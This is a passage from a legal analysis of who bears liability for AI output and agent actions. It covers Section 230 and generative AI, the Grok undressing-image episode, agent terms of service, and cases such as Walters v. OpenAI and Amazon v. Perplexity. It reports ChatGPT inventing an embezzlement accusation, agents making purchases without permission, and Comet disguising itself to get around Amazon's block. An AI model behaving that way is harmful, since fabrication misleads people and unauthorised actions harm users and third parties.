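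The phrase "neutral tools" comes from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a case about a website for finding roommates. The site made users state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, using drop-down menus, and then matched people on their answers. Housing groups argued that this was illegal discrimination. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the site had helped to develop the discriminatory content because it wrote the questions and required the answers. The site was still immune for an open comments box, where some users wrote discriminatory things without prompting.

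Under the court's test, a site loses immunity if it "contributes materially" to what makes the content unlawful. Providing neutral tools that people then misuse isn't a material contribution, so a search engine isn't responsible when someone searches for a "white roommate". An editor can also fix a user's spelling without losing immunity, but would lose it by deleting the "not" from "he did not steal the artwork".

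A company that loses immunity can still win the case. Four years later the same court decided that the housing discrimination law didn't apply to choosing a roommate, and the website won.

### Five designs

Suppose a blogger falsely writes that a restaurant called Rosa's gave a customer food poisoning. A user asks an AI system about Rosa's, and the restaurant later sues the developer.

| Design | What the system produces | Who provided the information | Is the developer immune? |
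|---|---|---|---|
| Search result | A link to the blog post | The blogger | Yes |
| Quoted extract | The blogger's sentence, word for word | The blogger | Usually |
| Generated summary | "Rosa's has poisoned several customers" | The blogger and the developer | Probably not for what the model added |
| Agent that posts | A warning it writes and posts on a review site | Mostly the developer | Probably not |
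| Agent that buys | A cancelled booking and a paid deposit elsewhere | Not relevant, since the claim isn't about published information | No |

Platforms that only quote other people's text are fairly safe from liability, even when the result is misleading. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man sued because Google's search preview showed his name right after the words "indecency with a child", which came from a different court case. A federal appeals court found Google immune. But Henderson and colleagues give an example where a court might not grant immunity. An AI system that could only quote was asked what to do during a seizure, and it returned the part of a medical website that listed what not to do. Every word came from the website, but the selection made the answer dangerous, much like deleting the "not" from a warning.

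Summaries are the most uncertain case. A developer could cite *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit found Yelp immune for a star rating that it calculated from users' reviews. A summary that fairly condenses ten reviews looks similar to that rating, but the claim about several customers doesn't, because no source contains it. A court might therefore have to go through the summary sentence by sentence.

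An agent that posts a review has usually written it, so the developer has a weak claim that someone else provided the content. The review site would still be immune because it only hosts the review. Asking the user to confirm the post wouldn't do much for the developer's immunity. The user who approves the text may share responsibility for it, but the model still wrote it. In negligence, by contrast, a useful confirmation prompt can remove most of the developer's expected liability.

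Purchases don't meet the second condition, because spending someone's money isn't publishing. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court refused Amazon immunity over a laptop battery that another company had sold on Amazon's site, because the claim concerned Amazon's role in the sale. A developer whose agent buys eggs without permission would face the same problem. Calling the agent a tool wouldn't help, because the purchase still wouldn't be someone else's speech.

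Training also affects the case for immunity. Companies often pay contractors to write or rate answers used to make a model more helpful and less harmful. Henderson and colleagues argue that this makes the output look more like the company's own speech, whereas ratings that users give without the company's direction may count as third-party content. A business that hosts another company's model could be immune even if the model's developer isn't.

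### What courts have decided

The best-known judicial comment on AI and Section 230 is a remark Justice Neil Gorsuch made at the February 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*. The family of a woman killed in the 2015 Paris attacks had sued over YouTube's recommendations of Islamic State videos. Gorsuch said that AI "generates poetry" and "polemics", and that such content "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" and so isn't protected. He then asked the lawyer to "assume that's right" and went back to YouTube. The Supreme Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

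Gorsuch's four verbs come from the statute, which covers software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content." A summary is arguably a digest, which gives developers an argument he didn't address. But being a covered service meets only the first condition for immunity. Reason reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, thinks chatbots fall outside it.

*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) narrowed the immunity for recommendations. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after TikTok's algorithm showed her a video of a "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. A trial judge dismissed her mother's suit because a user had made the video. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and nearby states, revived much of the suit, reasoning that TikTok's choice of what to recommend was its own expression. By that reasoning, an answer an AI writes should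 count even more clearly as the company's own expression. But other appeals courts had ruled in 2019 that recommendation algorithms were protected, so whether a company is immune depends partly on where the claimant sues.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is two rulings that Judge Richard Seeborg issued in California on 24 March 2026. Both involved scam investment ads on Meta's platforms. In *Suddeth*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads, and Seeborg found Meta immune because its tools were neutral and the scammers had supplied the fraudulent content. In *Bouck*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's generative AI had created some of the text and images, and Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the AI would never have produced the text without the scammers' input but concluded that the "language is still the creation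 of Meta".

Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* in June because federal securities law blocked the claims, according to *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog. The plaintiffs had avoided Section 230 by arguing that Meta itself made false statements, but that argument brought their claims under the securities rules. Like the *Garcia* decision, the March ruling was a trial judge's early view of untested allegations, so it is only weak evidence of how other courts might treat generated text.

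Whether Section 230 immunity covers chatbots is an open question in late 2026, but the signs favour claimants. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, found no court that had explicitly extended the immunity to generative AI output. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, goes too far in reporting that courts have rejected Section 230 for chatbots, since *Bouck* was about advertising software. In August, the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) that courts had yet to settle the question for generative AI that transforms or summarises content.

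Congress also hasn't settled whether Section 230 covers generative AI. In 2023, Senator Josh Hawley proposed the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have excluded it, but the bill never became law. Henderson and colleagues note that such bills have a drawback, because proposing an exclusion suggests that the existing law might otherwise cover AI.

### Who has claimed the immunity

Meta has claimed Section 230 immunity most openly, in *Bouck* and *Suddeth*. *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it did so again in August 2026, over fake ads that used real investment advisers' faces. Meta is an unusual AI developer, though, because it also runs platforms that host other people's content.

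Character Technologies had not used the Section 230 defence in *Garcia* by October 2025, when a lawyer told Fortune (2025) that some AI companies seemed to recognise it was probably invalid for chatbots. The lawyer was guessing at their motives, and companies also have tactical reasons to avoid the defence, since a chatbot maker that wants free-speech protection for its output would struggle to argue that the output belongs to someone else. OpenAI reportedly listed Section 230 among its defences in the Raine case that November, but defendants routinely list every defence they might want later, so this shows little about how much OpenAI relies on it.

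The defence also became less useful in August 2026, when the Ninth Circuit held in a case against Meta that Section 230 protects companies from liability but not from being sued. As a result, a company that loses the argument at the start generally can't appeal until the case is over. *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the ruling affects 2,400 social media addiction suits. AI developers on the west coast whose immunity claims fail could now face years of litigation in which claimants can read internal design documents.

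### The Grok images

In January 2026, X and its owner, Elon Musk, publicly defended the chatbot Grok by framing it as a tool. Grok is made by Musk's company xAI, which owned X at the time. From December 2024, paying users of X could tag Grok under a photo and ask for changes, and Grok would post the edited picture as a public reply. A year later, X opened image generation to everyone, and users began asking Grok to undress people, including children. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites estimates from The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

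At first Musk joined in, having Grok put his face on a picture of a man in a bikini and calling the result "perfect", according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). As criticism grew, he warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. X's safety account said those consequences would be the same as for uploading illegal content, according to the Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

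The comparison with uploading frames Grok purely as a tool. X only hosts an image that a user uploads, but when a user supplies a photo and types "remove her clothes", Grok adds the nudity. Under *Roommates.com* that looks like a material contribution, because the nudity makes the image unlawful. xAI could reply that Grok is a neutral tool that does what users ask. Seeborg's reasoning in *Bouck* is a problem for that reply, since the scammers had also told Meta's software what they wanted.

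The restrictions came in stages:

- On 8 January, xAI limited the feature on X, leaving it available to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office objected that this made unlawful images a premium service.
- Over the next few days, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.
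- On 14 January, California's attorney general announced an investigation. Musk posted that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors and stressed that Grok makes images only when users ask. The same day, X announced that it would stop Grok on X from editing photos of real people into revealing clothing.

X's statements blamed users, but it responded by changing the product. The timing suggests that pressure from governments influenced this response more than the "tool" label did, although bad publicity was growing at the same time and X never said which pressure led to the changes. It is harder to establish whether the framing made xAI careless in the first place. Virginia's attorney general offers a simpler explanation, alleging that xAI removed standard safeguards to win users for a "lagging product". This allegation fits the model described earlier, in which a developer that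 expects others to bear the harm pursues the extra revenue.

State officials held xAI responsible as well as its users. Thirty-five attorneys general wrote to the company in January, and *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* (Singer, Chun and colleagues, 2026) summarises their view that some of the behaviour was "a feature, not a bug", though they acknowledged that third parties were also involved. According to the D.C. Attorney General's office's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*, they demanded that xAI act against users who made illegal images, make Grok incapable of producing them, and let every X user decide whether Grok could edit their content.

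Most of the lawsuits are at an early stage. A South Carolina woman filed a proposed class action on 23 January, after Grok altered a photo of her fully clothed to show her in a bikini. Three Tennessee teenagers sued in March. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that xAI has asked the judge in the class action to move the case to Texas and to pause it during related criminal proceedings. Neither request depends on Section 230. Virginia and Oregon filed their own suits in November, and Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law. According to Barmann (2026), in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, SpaceXSI responded that people who try to make such material should be prosecuted.

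xAI has also gone to court itself. In July it sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man facing criminal charges, for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, believes this is the first suit by an AI company against a user over its own system's output. xAI relies on its terms of service to argue that Harwood should cover what his victims' lawsuits cost it. The complaint repeatedly calls Grok a "tool" and lists 52,222 suspended accounts, 73,604 reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material and at least 244 arrests in 2026.

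If those numbers are accurate, xAI has acted on its warnings to users. But suing users is a poor way to shift the cost of harm on this scale. Most individuals couldn't pay a large judgment, so xAI would still bear most of what it owed the victims. Punishing users also leaves the images in circulation. In another suit, a woman alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abusive images from a photo of her at age 11, and that he chose Grok because it was less restrictive than its competitors.

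### Does immunity make services safer?

Section 230 was partly a response to a 1995 decision against Prodigy, an early online service. A New York court treated Prodigy as the publisher of its users' posts because it moderated its message boards. A rival that didn't moderate had escaped liability in an earlier case, so companies could reduce their legal risk by not moderating. Congress removed that incentive with the immunity in (c)(1) and with (c)(2), which protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

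Supporters of broad immunity think it still works. In Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), Mike Masnick argues that early dismissal is the whole point of Section 230, because fighting even a meritless lawsuit is expensive. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, makes a similar case for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. A small forum that could face a trial over any post may delete everything risky or shut down. The law also protects some uses of AI for safety. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a California federal court found that X kept its immunity when it used AI to moderate content.

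Critics answer that the same immunity protects companies that do nothing. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an appeals court found AOL immune even though the victim of a hoax had complained to it repeatedly. Henderson and colleagues argue that an AI developer may also lose immunity by making its system safer. Suppose a health service that only quotes websites causes 3 units of harm a year, some of it by repeating dangerous advice. The developer could replace it with a generative version, trained to leave out that advice, that earns the same revenue and causes 1 unit of harm. If quoting is fully immune and generation isn't, the developer would be liable only for the safer version's harm, so it would make more money by keeping the dangerous one.

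This problem is real but probably limited to products that could plausibly qualify for immunity, such as search engines that are adding summaries. A chatbot or agent that already writes everything itself has little immunity to lose, so its developer risks little by adding filters and refusals. For example, blocking requests to undress people in Grok's image editor wouldn't have made xAI any more the creator of the images than it already was.

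Some legal advice pushes developers towards passive designs. Crowell & Moring's alert recommends avoiding prompts, rewrites and default settings that steer output based on its content, and keeping hosting separate from generating. This is direct evidence that lawyers want immunity to influence design, though not that any client followed the advice. The advice would discourage developers from building systems that rewrite a false accusation into a fair one, or agents that post on a user's behalf. Here tool framing therefore restrains what the system does, as in the second prediction of the earlier model. But this restraint is only loosely connected to safety, because immunity depends on who wrote the content and not on how dangerous it is.

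Henderson and colleagues want to preserve developers' incentive to intervene without granting them general immunity. They suggest that good-faith efforts to remove false speech shouldn't increase a developer's liability, and that developers who follow recognised best practices should get a safe harbour. Best practice is hard to define, though, while the technology changes every few months.

The European Union attaches more conditions to its protection. Under the Digital Services Act, a host isn't liable for illegal content that a user asked it to store, as long as the host doesn't know about the content or removes it quickly after finding out. AOL's inaction in *Zeran* would have put this protection at risk. A host can also lose the protection if it plays an active part in the content, so generated images raise the same doubts as in the US. But a host doesn't lose it just because it investigates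 and removes illegal content in good faith.

The largest platforms also have to assess and reduce the risks their services create. On 26 January the European Commission announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that it would examine whether X had done this before adding Grok's features in Europe. Because the Commission is examining X's preparations, X can't defend itself just by showing that a user typed the prompt.

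## Terms of service that make the user responsible for an agent's actions

Developers write their own terms of service, so they can make users accept responsibility for an agent before it has done anything, whereas immunity only helps a developer if a court agrees that it applies. These terms are some of the best evidence of how companies want to divide the losses.

### What the clauses cover

Section 14 of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, covers Dots, the company's personal agents. Users are responsible for supervising Dots, for what Dots do and share on their behalf, and for the transactions Dots make. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on 27 October, govern the consumer version of Grok outside X. They make the user responsible for "Agentic Actions", which include browsing, running code, sending messages and dealing with banks. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms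 of Service* (2025) have a similar clause for "Actions", meaning what Claude does in other software on the user's behalf. Google Cloud's terms for businesses make the customer "solely responsible" for an agent's actions. The broadest clause is in Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms*, which come from an affiliate of SpaceXSI.

| Terms | Who authorises | Who supervises | Who pays | What the user must set up | Exceptions |
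|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Dots) | The user, by giving access, authority and instructions | The user, in proportion to the stakes | The user, for transactions on the user's behalf | Instructions, limits and purchase guidance | None in the agent section |
| SpaceXSI (Grok) | The user, by directing actions and connecting services | The user | The user, who also indemnifies SpaceXSI | Safeguards, testing and monitoring | The damages cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct; European consumers owe no indemnity |
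| Cursor (Grok Bot) | The customer, by requesting, approving, configuring or permitting actions | The customer, with human review of risky actions | The customer | Permissions, approval requirements and spending limits | Losses directly caused by gross negligence or wilful misconduct; personal data duties |
| Anthropic (Claude) | The user, by directing Claude | The user, who must check results independently | The user, who also indemnifies Anthropic | No specific controls | Only what the law requires |
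| Google Cloud (business agents) | The customer, by connecting the agent to data and systems | The customer, when agents run in live systems | The customer | Access to data, applications and systems | None in the agent clause |

If one of OpenAI's Dots bought Fowler's eggs today, section 14 would probably make him responsible for the $31.43, even if OpenAI's confirmation step had failed. He could argue that the wording "on your behalf" doesn't cover a purchase he never asked for. OpenAI also tells users to raise errors promptly with their bank or payment provider, which directs complaints away from OpenAI.

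A Grok Bot customer would have a weaker argument. Cursor makes customers responsible for all the bot's actions, "whether or not such actions were intended, anticipated, or authorized". Customers must set up approval requirements, but Cursor calls these controls "aids only" and accepts no liability if they fail to stop an action. A customer who switched on every safeguard would still have to pay for the eggs, unless Cursor had been grossly negligent (far more careless than in an ordinary mistake) or had acted wilfully.

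Even when a user has a valid claim, the terms limit how much they can recover. SpaceXSI caps most claims at what the user has paid or $100, whichever is greater. Anthropic uses the greater of the last six months' fees or $100, so the cap is $120 for someone who pays $20 a month. An agent with access to a bank account or a company's files could cause far larger losses.

Google gives consumers a similar message on its help pages, which are guidance and not obviously part of any contract. *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* makes the user responsible for Gemini's actions, "including mistakes and unexpected results like purchases". *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* calls active supervision the most important protection when using Spark, even though this personal agent can run scheduled tasks in the background while users are away.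 The same page warns that users who are offline may be unable to stop an unintended action.

Meta puts more emphasis on its own controls, at least in its publicity. It promises in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that a separate system called Sentinel must approve anything its Muse agent sends to the internet, and that Muse will check with users before it makes a purchase or sends an email. Users choose which apps Muse can access and can read a record of what it has done. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* adds that purchases through Link, a payment service from Stripe, come with Link's purchase protections, so shoppers may get some cover, though from a payment company's scheme.

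Meta has used stricter language elsewhere. Digital Today reports that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, changed its terms within days of Meta buying it in March 2026, so that users "must take full responsibility" for their agents' actions. Meta's position there is different because users bring their own agents to Moltbook.

Google Cloud's terms transfer risk in a less obvious way. Google promises to protect business customers if someone sues them because text or images from its models infringe intellectual property rights. But the promise covers "Generated Output", and the terms exclude an agent's actions from that category. If Gemini writes a product description that copies a competitor's, Google may have to cover the claim. If an agent finds the competitor's photograph and publishes it on the customer's site, Google can argue that this was an action and the customer must pay. A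 customer who moves from generating text to using agents can therefore take on more of the risk as the system does more by itself.

### Autonomous systems, user's acts

These contracts describe the product as an agent but assign losses as though it were a tool. SpaceXSI refers to "autonomous actions on your behalf" and makes the user responsible for them. Google Cloud defines agents as systems that act "in a supervised or autonomous manner", but the customer's responsibility is the same in both cases. X told users in *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) that its October terms would "better reflect" their responsibility for features that act autonomously.

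OpenAI's document makes users responsible both for what they do with the software and for what the software does. Section 7, on connecting ChatGPT to other apps, makes them solely responsible for "the actions you take using Apps". Section 14 makes them responsible for actions that Dots take.

Making users responsible for an AI agent's actions can be consistent with treating it as an agent, since employers often pay for harm done by employees who make their own decisions. But an employer chooses and trains those employees, whereas a user of Grok Bot can only adjust the settings Cursor provides. Under agency law, principals also generally aren't bound by what a legal agent does without authority, unless they led others to think the agent had it. Cursor's customers accept responsibility for unauthorised actions without getting the loyalty that a legal agent would owe them.

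California's ban on blaming the machine doesn't help them, because these clauses let the developer blame the user instead.

Loyal Agents, a project that wants agent providers to accept defined duties of loyalty and care, surveyed the terms for consumer versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. It found that none contained a "no-agency" clause, in which a company denies being its customer's legal agent. It classified all four as shifting risk to the user implicitly, through warnings and liability limits, and found that paying for a subscription made no real difference.

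The business contracts were more explicit. OpenAI's services agreement stated that the company and its customer are "not legal partners or agents but are independent contractors", and xAI's enterprise terms also denied any agency relationship. This is poor evidence that either company was worried about AI agents in particular, because lawyers have put the same disclaimer in contracts for office cleaning and software licences for decades. The clauses also concern the company's status, not the software's. They make it harder for a business customer to claim that OpenAI owed it loyalty, for instance a duty not to favour one supplier over another, because the customer has signed a contract that denies such a relationship. Consumers have not signed a similar denial, though nobody has promised them loyalty.

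Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues found an earlier version of this pattern in *Private Ordering and Generative AI* (2024). They mapped the terms of a range of generative AI providers between January and March 2023, looking mainly at copyright and data protection. They describe a "platformisation paradigm", in which providers present themselves as neutral intermediaries, like search engines or social networks, although their systems generate the content. The providers thereby disclaim responsibility for what users do, as a platform would, without accepting the duties that laws increasingly impose on platforms. The study was a pilot and predates the current agents, but the newer clauses extend the same idea from content to actions. The comparison with a platform is weaker for actions, because someone who asks an agent for cheap eggs hasn't chosen the shop or pressed "buy", whereas someone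 who posts on a social network has at least written the post.

Few users will know they have agreed to these terms. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked the browsing of 48,154 people on the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in a thousand retail shoppers opened the licence agreement. People may be more careful with an agent that can spend their money, but the finding weakens the earlier objection that users will demand a lower price in return for bearing the losses.

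### Who has made the purchase?

The shop that sold the eggs can keep the money without relying on OpenAI's terms. Almost every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999, and New York has its own equivalent. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing each step. UETA's official comments treat the program as the tool of the person using it, and the word "agent" doesn't make it a legal agent.

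Under Section 14 of the act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or read the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with an individual. According to the comments, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it resulted from that person's act, which under the comments includes acts carried out through an electronic agent. Together, these rules let a shop treat a checkout completed by Fowler's software as Fowler's own order.

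The drafters of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) located intention in the programming and use of a system, which works well when one company programs and uses its own ordering system. It is less clear how this applies to a consumer agent that OpenAI programs and someone else uses. UETA establishes whom the shop should charge, but not whether OpenAI should reimburse the user.

It is also unclear how far the rules extend, because the drafters were thinking of software that follows preset instructions. They predicted that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to adapt the definition. A court could decide that a purchase far outside the user's instructions wasn't the user's act, but a shop that received a normal-looking order would have a good argument for being paid.

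Section 10 of UETA lets an individual cancel a transaction if they made an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent and the system gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual has to report the error promptly, return any goods as instructed and not have benefited from them. The rule suits someone who types 100 cartons instead of 10 on a website with no review page. It is poorly suited to errors made by the shopper's own agent, and a shop with a review page can point out that the agent clicked through it. The parties can't waive this protection by contract, but it encourages shops rather than agent developers to add a confirmation step.

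US credit card law may help more. It limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, and defines such use as use by someone without actual, implied or apparent authority. Agent language raised a similar question about Fowler's eggs. A bank could argue that anyone who gives an agent a card has authorised it to buy things, while the cardholder could reply that they only authorised it to compare prices. OpenAI's terms can't take away the cardholder's rights against the bank, though the bank might cite those terms to show that the cardholder accepted responsibility for the agent's purchases.

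### Air Canada and Workday

Two cases about other automated systems suggest how courts treat the businesses behind them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered advice that the airline's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket immediately and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days, but it linked to a page that gave the opposite rule.

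Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions "a remarkable submission". He treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website, and held that the airline had been careless about the accuracy of its information and that customers didn't have to check one part of the website against another. He ordered the airline to pay a total of C$812.02.

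Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract. It referred to its tariff but didn't give the tribunal the relevant part, and Rivers refused to assume that a contractual defence existed. So the case doesn't establish that a well-drafted disclaimer would have failed. It concerned a deployer and its own customer, and the decision doesn't bind other courts. The main lesson for deployers is only that a business that uses software to communicate with customers will probably be treated as having made the software's statements itself.

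*Mobley v. Workday* is more important for developers because Workday supplies software to other businesses. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. US discrimination laws cover employers and their agents, so Mobley argued that Workday was acting as the employers' agent.

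In July 2024, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, allowed that argument to proceed. The complaint alleged that employers had delegated a traditional part of hiring to Workday, because its software recommended some candidates and rejected others. Lin contrasted this with a spreadsheet or an email program. An employer might use either to sort applicants by its own criteria, but that would not make the supplier its agent. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination and the theory that Workday was an employment agency.

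The ruling treats Workday as the agent and doesn't make its software a legal person. It exposed Workday to claims that only its customers would otherwise have faced, and it didn't let anyone avoid liability by blaming the software. In May 2025, Lin allowed the age discrimination claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over, and in July she extended it to people screened with HiredScore, a product Workday had bought. Workday denies discriminating, and neither order decided whether it had.

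A no-agency clause wouldn't necessarily have protected Workday. Under the *Restatement* on agency, courts look at the actual relationship, and the contract's label doesn't control the result. Mobley also wasn't a party to Workday's contracts with employers.

Lin's comparison with a spreadsheet gives suppliers a reason to limit autonomy. Workday has stressed that its customers control their own hiring decisions. A supplier that wants its software to be treated like a spreadsheet could let it organise applications but leave every rejection to a person. In the earlier model, this is the case where the tool label restrains autonomy. But the supplier might change very little, for example by adding a button that lets a recruiter reject 500 people at once. Whether that would satisfy a court depends on how closely the court examines who really made the decision.

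### Where the terms stop working

Consumer law gives these clauses less effect than they appear to have. Many US courts refuse to enforce a term that excuses a company's gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing, which is probably why both SpaceXSI and Cursor make exceptions for them. Courts can also refuse to enforce unconscionably one-sided terms. In the EU, a standard term doesn't bind consumers if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at their expense. British law prevents a business from excluding liability to consumers for death or injury that its negligence causes.

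SpaceXSI has adjusted its contract accordingly. European consumers don't have to indemnify the company, and it accepts responsibility for losses that its breach of the terms causes or that were reasonably foreseeable when the user signed up. The same mistake by Grok could therefore cost SpaceXSI more in Ireland than in Texas. Comparing how much Grok does without approval in each place would be a good test of whether liability affects design. Google's Spark is harder to test this way because Google doesn't offer it in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. The reason could be liability, but it could equally be privacy or competition law. Google's (2026) summary of the July changes to its general terms for European users includes mobile data costs and a withdrawal button but nothing about agents.

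The terms protect the developer even less against claims by third parties. A contract binds only the people who agree to it, so the tenant whose heating failed can sue the developer regardless of what the landlord accepted, and the damages cap doesn't apply to the tenant's claim.

The developer can try to recover what it pays through an indemnity. In the heating example, the developer owes the tenant $200,000 if the landlord pays its own share. An indemnity covering every claim related to the landlord's use would let the developer recover that $200,000 from the landlord, reducing its loss to zero. If the landlord has no money, the developer owes more and the indemnity is worthless. xAI has the same problem with Terry Harwood.

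The wording of SpaceXSI's indemnity may also make it harder to enforce. Texas law governs the company's US terms, and since 1987 the Texas Supreme Court has required a company that wants an indemnity for its own negligence to say so specifically. SpaceXSI mentions negligence in its liability limits but not in its indemnity, which covers claims "arising from or related to your use of the Service". A user could argue that the indemnity doesn't apply when SpaceXSI was negligent, and those are the claims the company would most want to pass on.

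In the earlier model, the clauses could still affect autonomy. Suppose the terms free the developer from liability for users' losses, while third parties recover all of theirs from the developer. The developer is then liable only for the third parties' share of the harm. With the earlier numbers, and users who don't foresee their losses, the developer chooses the system that never asks for confirmation if third parties suffer less than two sevenths of the harm.

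A shopping agent easily fits that description, since most of its mistakes cost the person whose card it uses. An agent that deletes its owner's files also fits, but one that runs the heating for other people doesn't. The contracts therefore most weaken the developer's incentive to take care where product liability law also tends not to apply, which is when the loss is purely financial or consists of business data. This conclusion comes from the model and not from the contracts, none of which includes the company's reasons for choosing a particular level of autonomy. A developer whose agent annoyed customers with bad purchases would also lose some of them, whatever its terms.

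### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

The *Terms of Service* of Unity, which makes software for building games, treat anything an AI agent does through a customer's account as the customer's own act, so the customer is responsible if the agent breaks the rules. Booking platforms, including Resy, have instead told customers not to use automated agents on them, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*.

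Amazon took this disagreement to court in November 2025, when it sued Perplexity, the AI search company behind the Comet browser. Comet's assistant can find and buy products for a user who is logged in to Amazon. Amazon alleged that Comet disguised the assistant's activity as a person browsing in Google Chrome, and that Perplexity ignored requests to stop and released an update within a day to get around a technical block. Amazon sued under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law, which both prohibit accessing computers without permission.

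Perplexity answered that the assistant works for the user and has the same permissions as the user. In web jargon, a browser has always been a "user agent", and nobody expects Chrome to get a shop's permission before opening its site. On this view, Comet is the customer's tool and doesn't have to identify itself. Perplexity also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising, since software that goes straight to the cheapest suitable product skips the sponsored ones. Amazon argued that an outside service that shops for people should identify itself and respect a shop's decision not to deal with it, as a food delivery company does with restaurants.

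On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney issued a preliminary injunction to stop Perplexity from entering Amazon customers' password-protected accounts. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had done so with the customers' permission but not Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold later that month, which let Comet keep shopping on Amazon for the time being. A preliminary injunction reflects a judge's early view of who is likely to win and is not a final ruling on the law.

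Chesney's reasoning follows *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a Ninth Circuit case about Power, a company that collected people's social media accounts in one place. Users had willingly given Power their Facebook passwords, but the court held that their permission was no longer enough once Facebook had sent Power a letter telling it to stay out. The court compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank carrying a shotgun. The bank can refuse to let that person in, even though the friend gave permission.

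Chesney treated Perplexity as the one entering the account, although the user had logged in and asked for the purchase. Perplexity's agreement with its users can't change that, since Amazon isn't a party to it. If this approach survives on appeal, a developer could be liable to a website for a visit that the developer's terms attribute to the user.

The dispute could also affect how much agents do alone. A developer that wants courts to see its agent as the user's instrument has some reason to keep the user involved in each purchase, because a browser that shops for a week without supervision looks less like an ordinary browser such as Chrome. Amazon's preferred rule would instead let websites set conditions for admitting agents, so a shop could require confirmation before checkout. The shop could also use that power to exclude a safer competitor to its own shopping assistant.

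## Disclaimers and statements of intended use

Unlike a contract, a disclaimer can protect a developer against people who never agreed to it. Developers use disclaimers to warn readers not to trust an output, which weakens the legal claims of anyone who relies on it or complains that other people believed it. They also use them to state what a product is for, which can keep it out of a regulated category.

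### *Walters v. OpenAI*

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edits a firearms news site, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had filed against Washington state's attorney general. He pasted in parts of the complaint and got an accurate summary. When he then gave it a link to the whole document, ChatGPT replied that it couldn't access the internet. He kept trying, and it produced a summary that falsely said the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. When Riehl asked for news reports, ChatGPT said its knowledge ended in September 2021, long before the lawsuit. Riehl worked out within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

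Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost in May 2025. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) sets out the court's three grounds:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as a statement of actual facts, which Georgia law requires for defamation.
- Walters had no evidence that OpenAI was careless. He argued that releasing a system known to make things up was careless in itself, but Judge Tracie Cason answered that this would amount to strict liability.
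- Walters admitted that he had suffered no harm.

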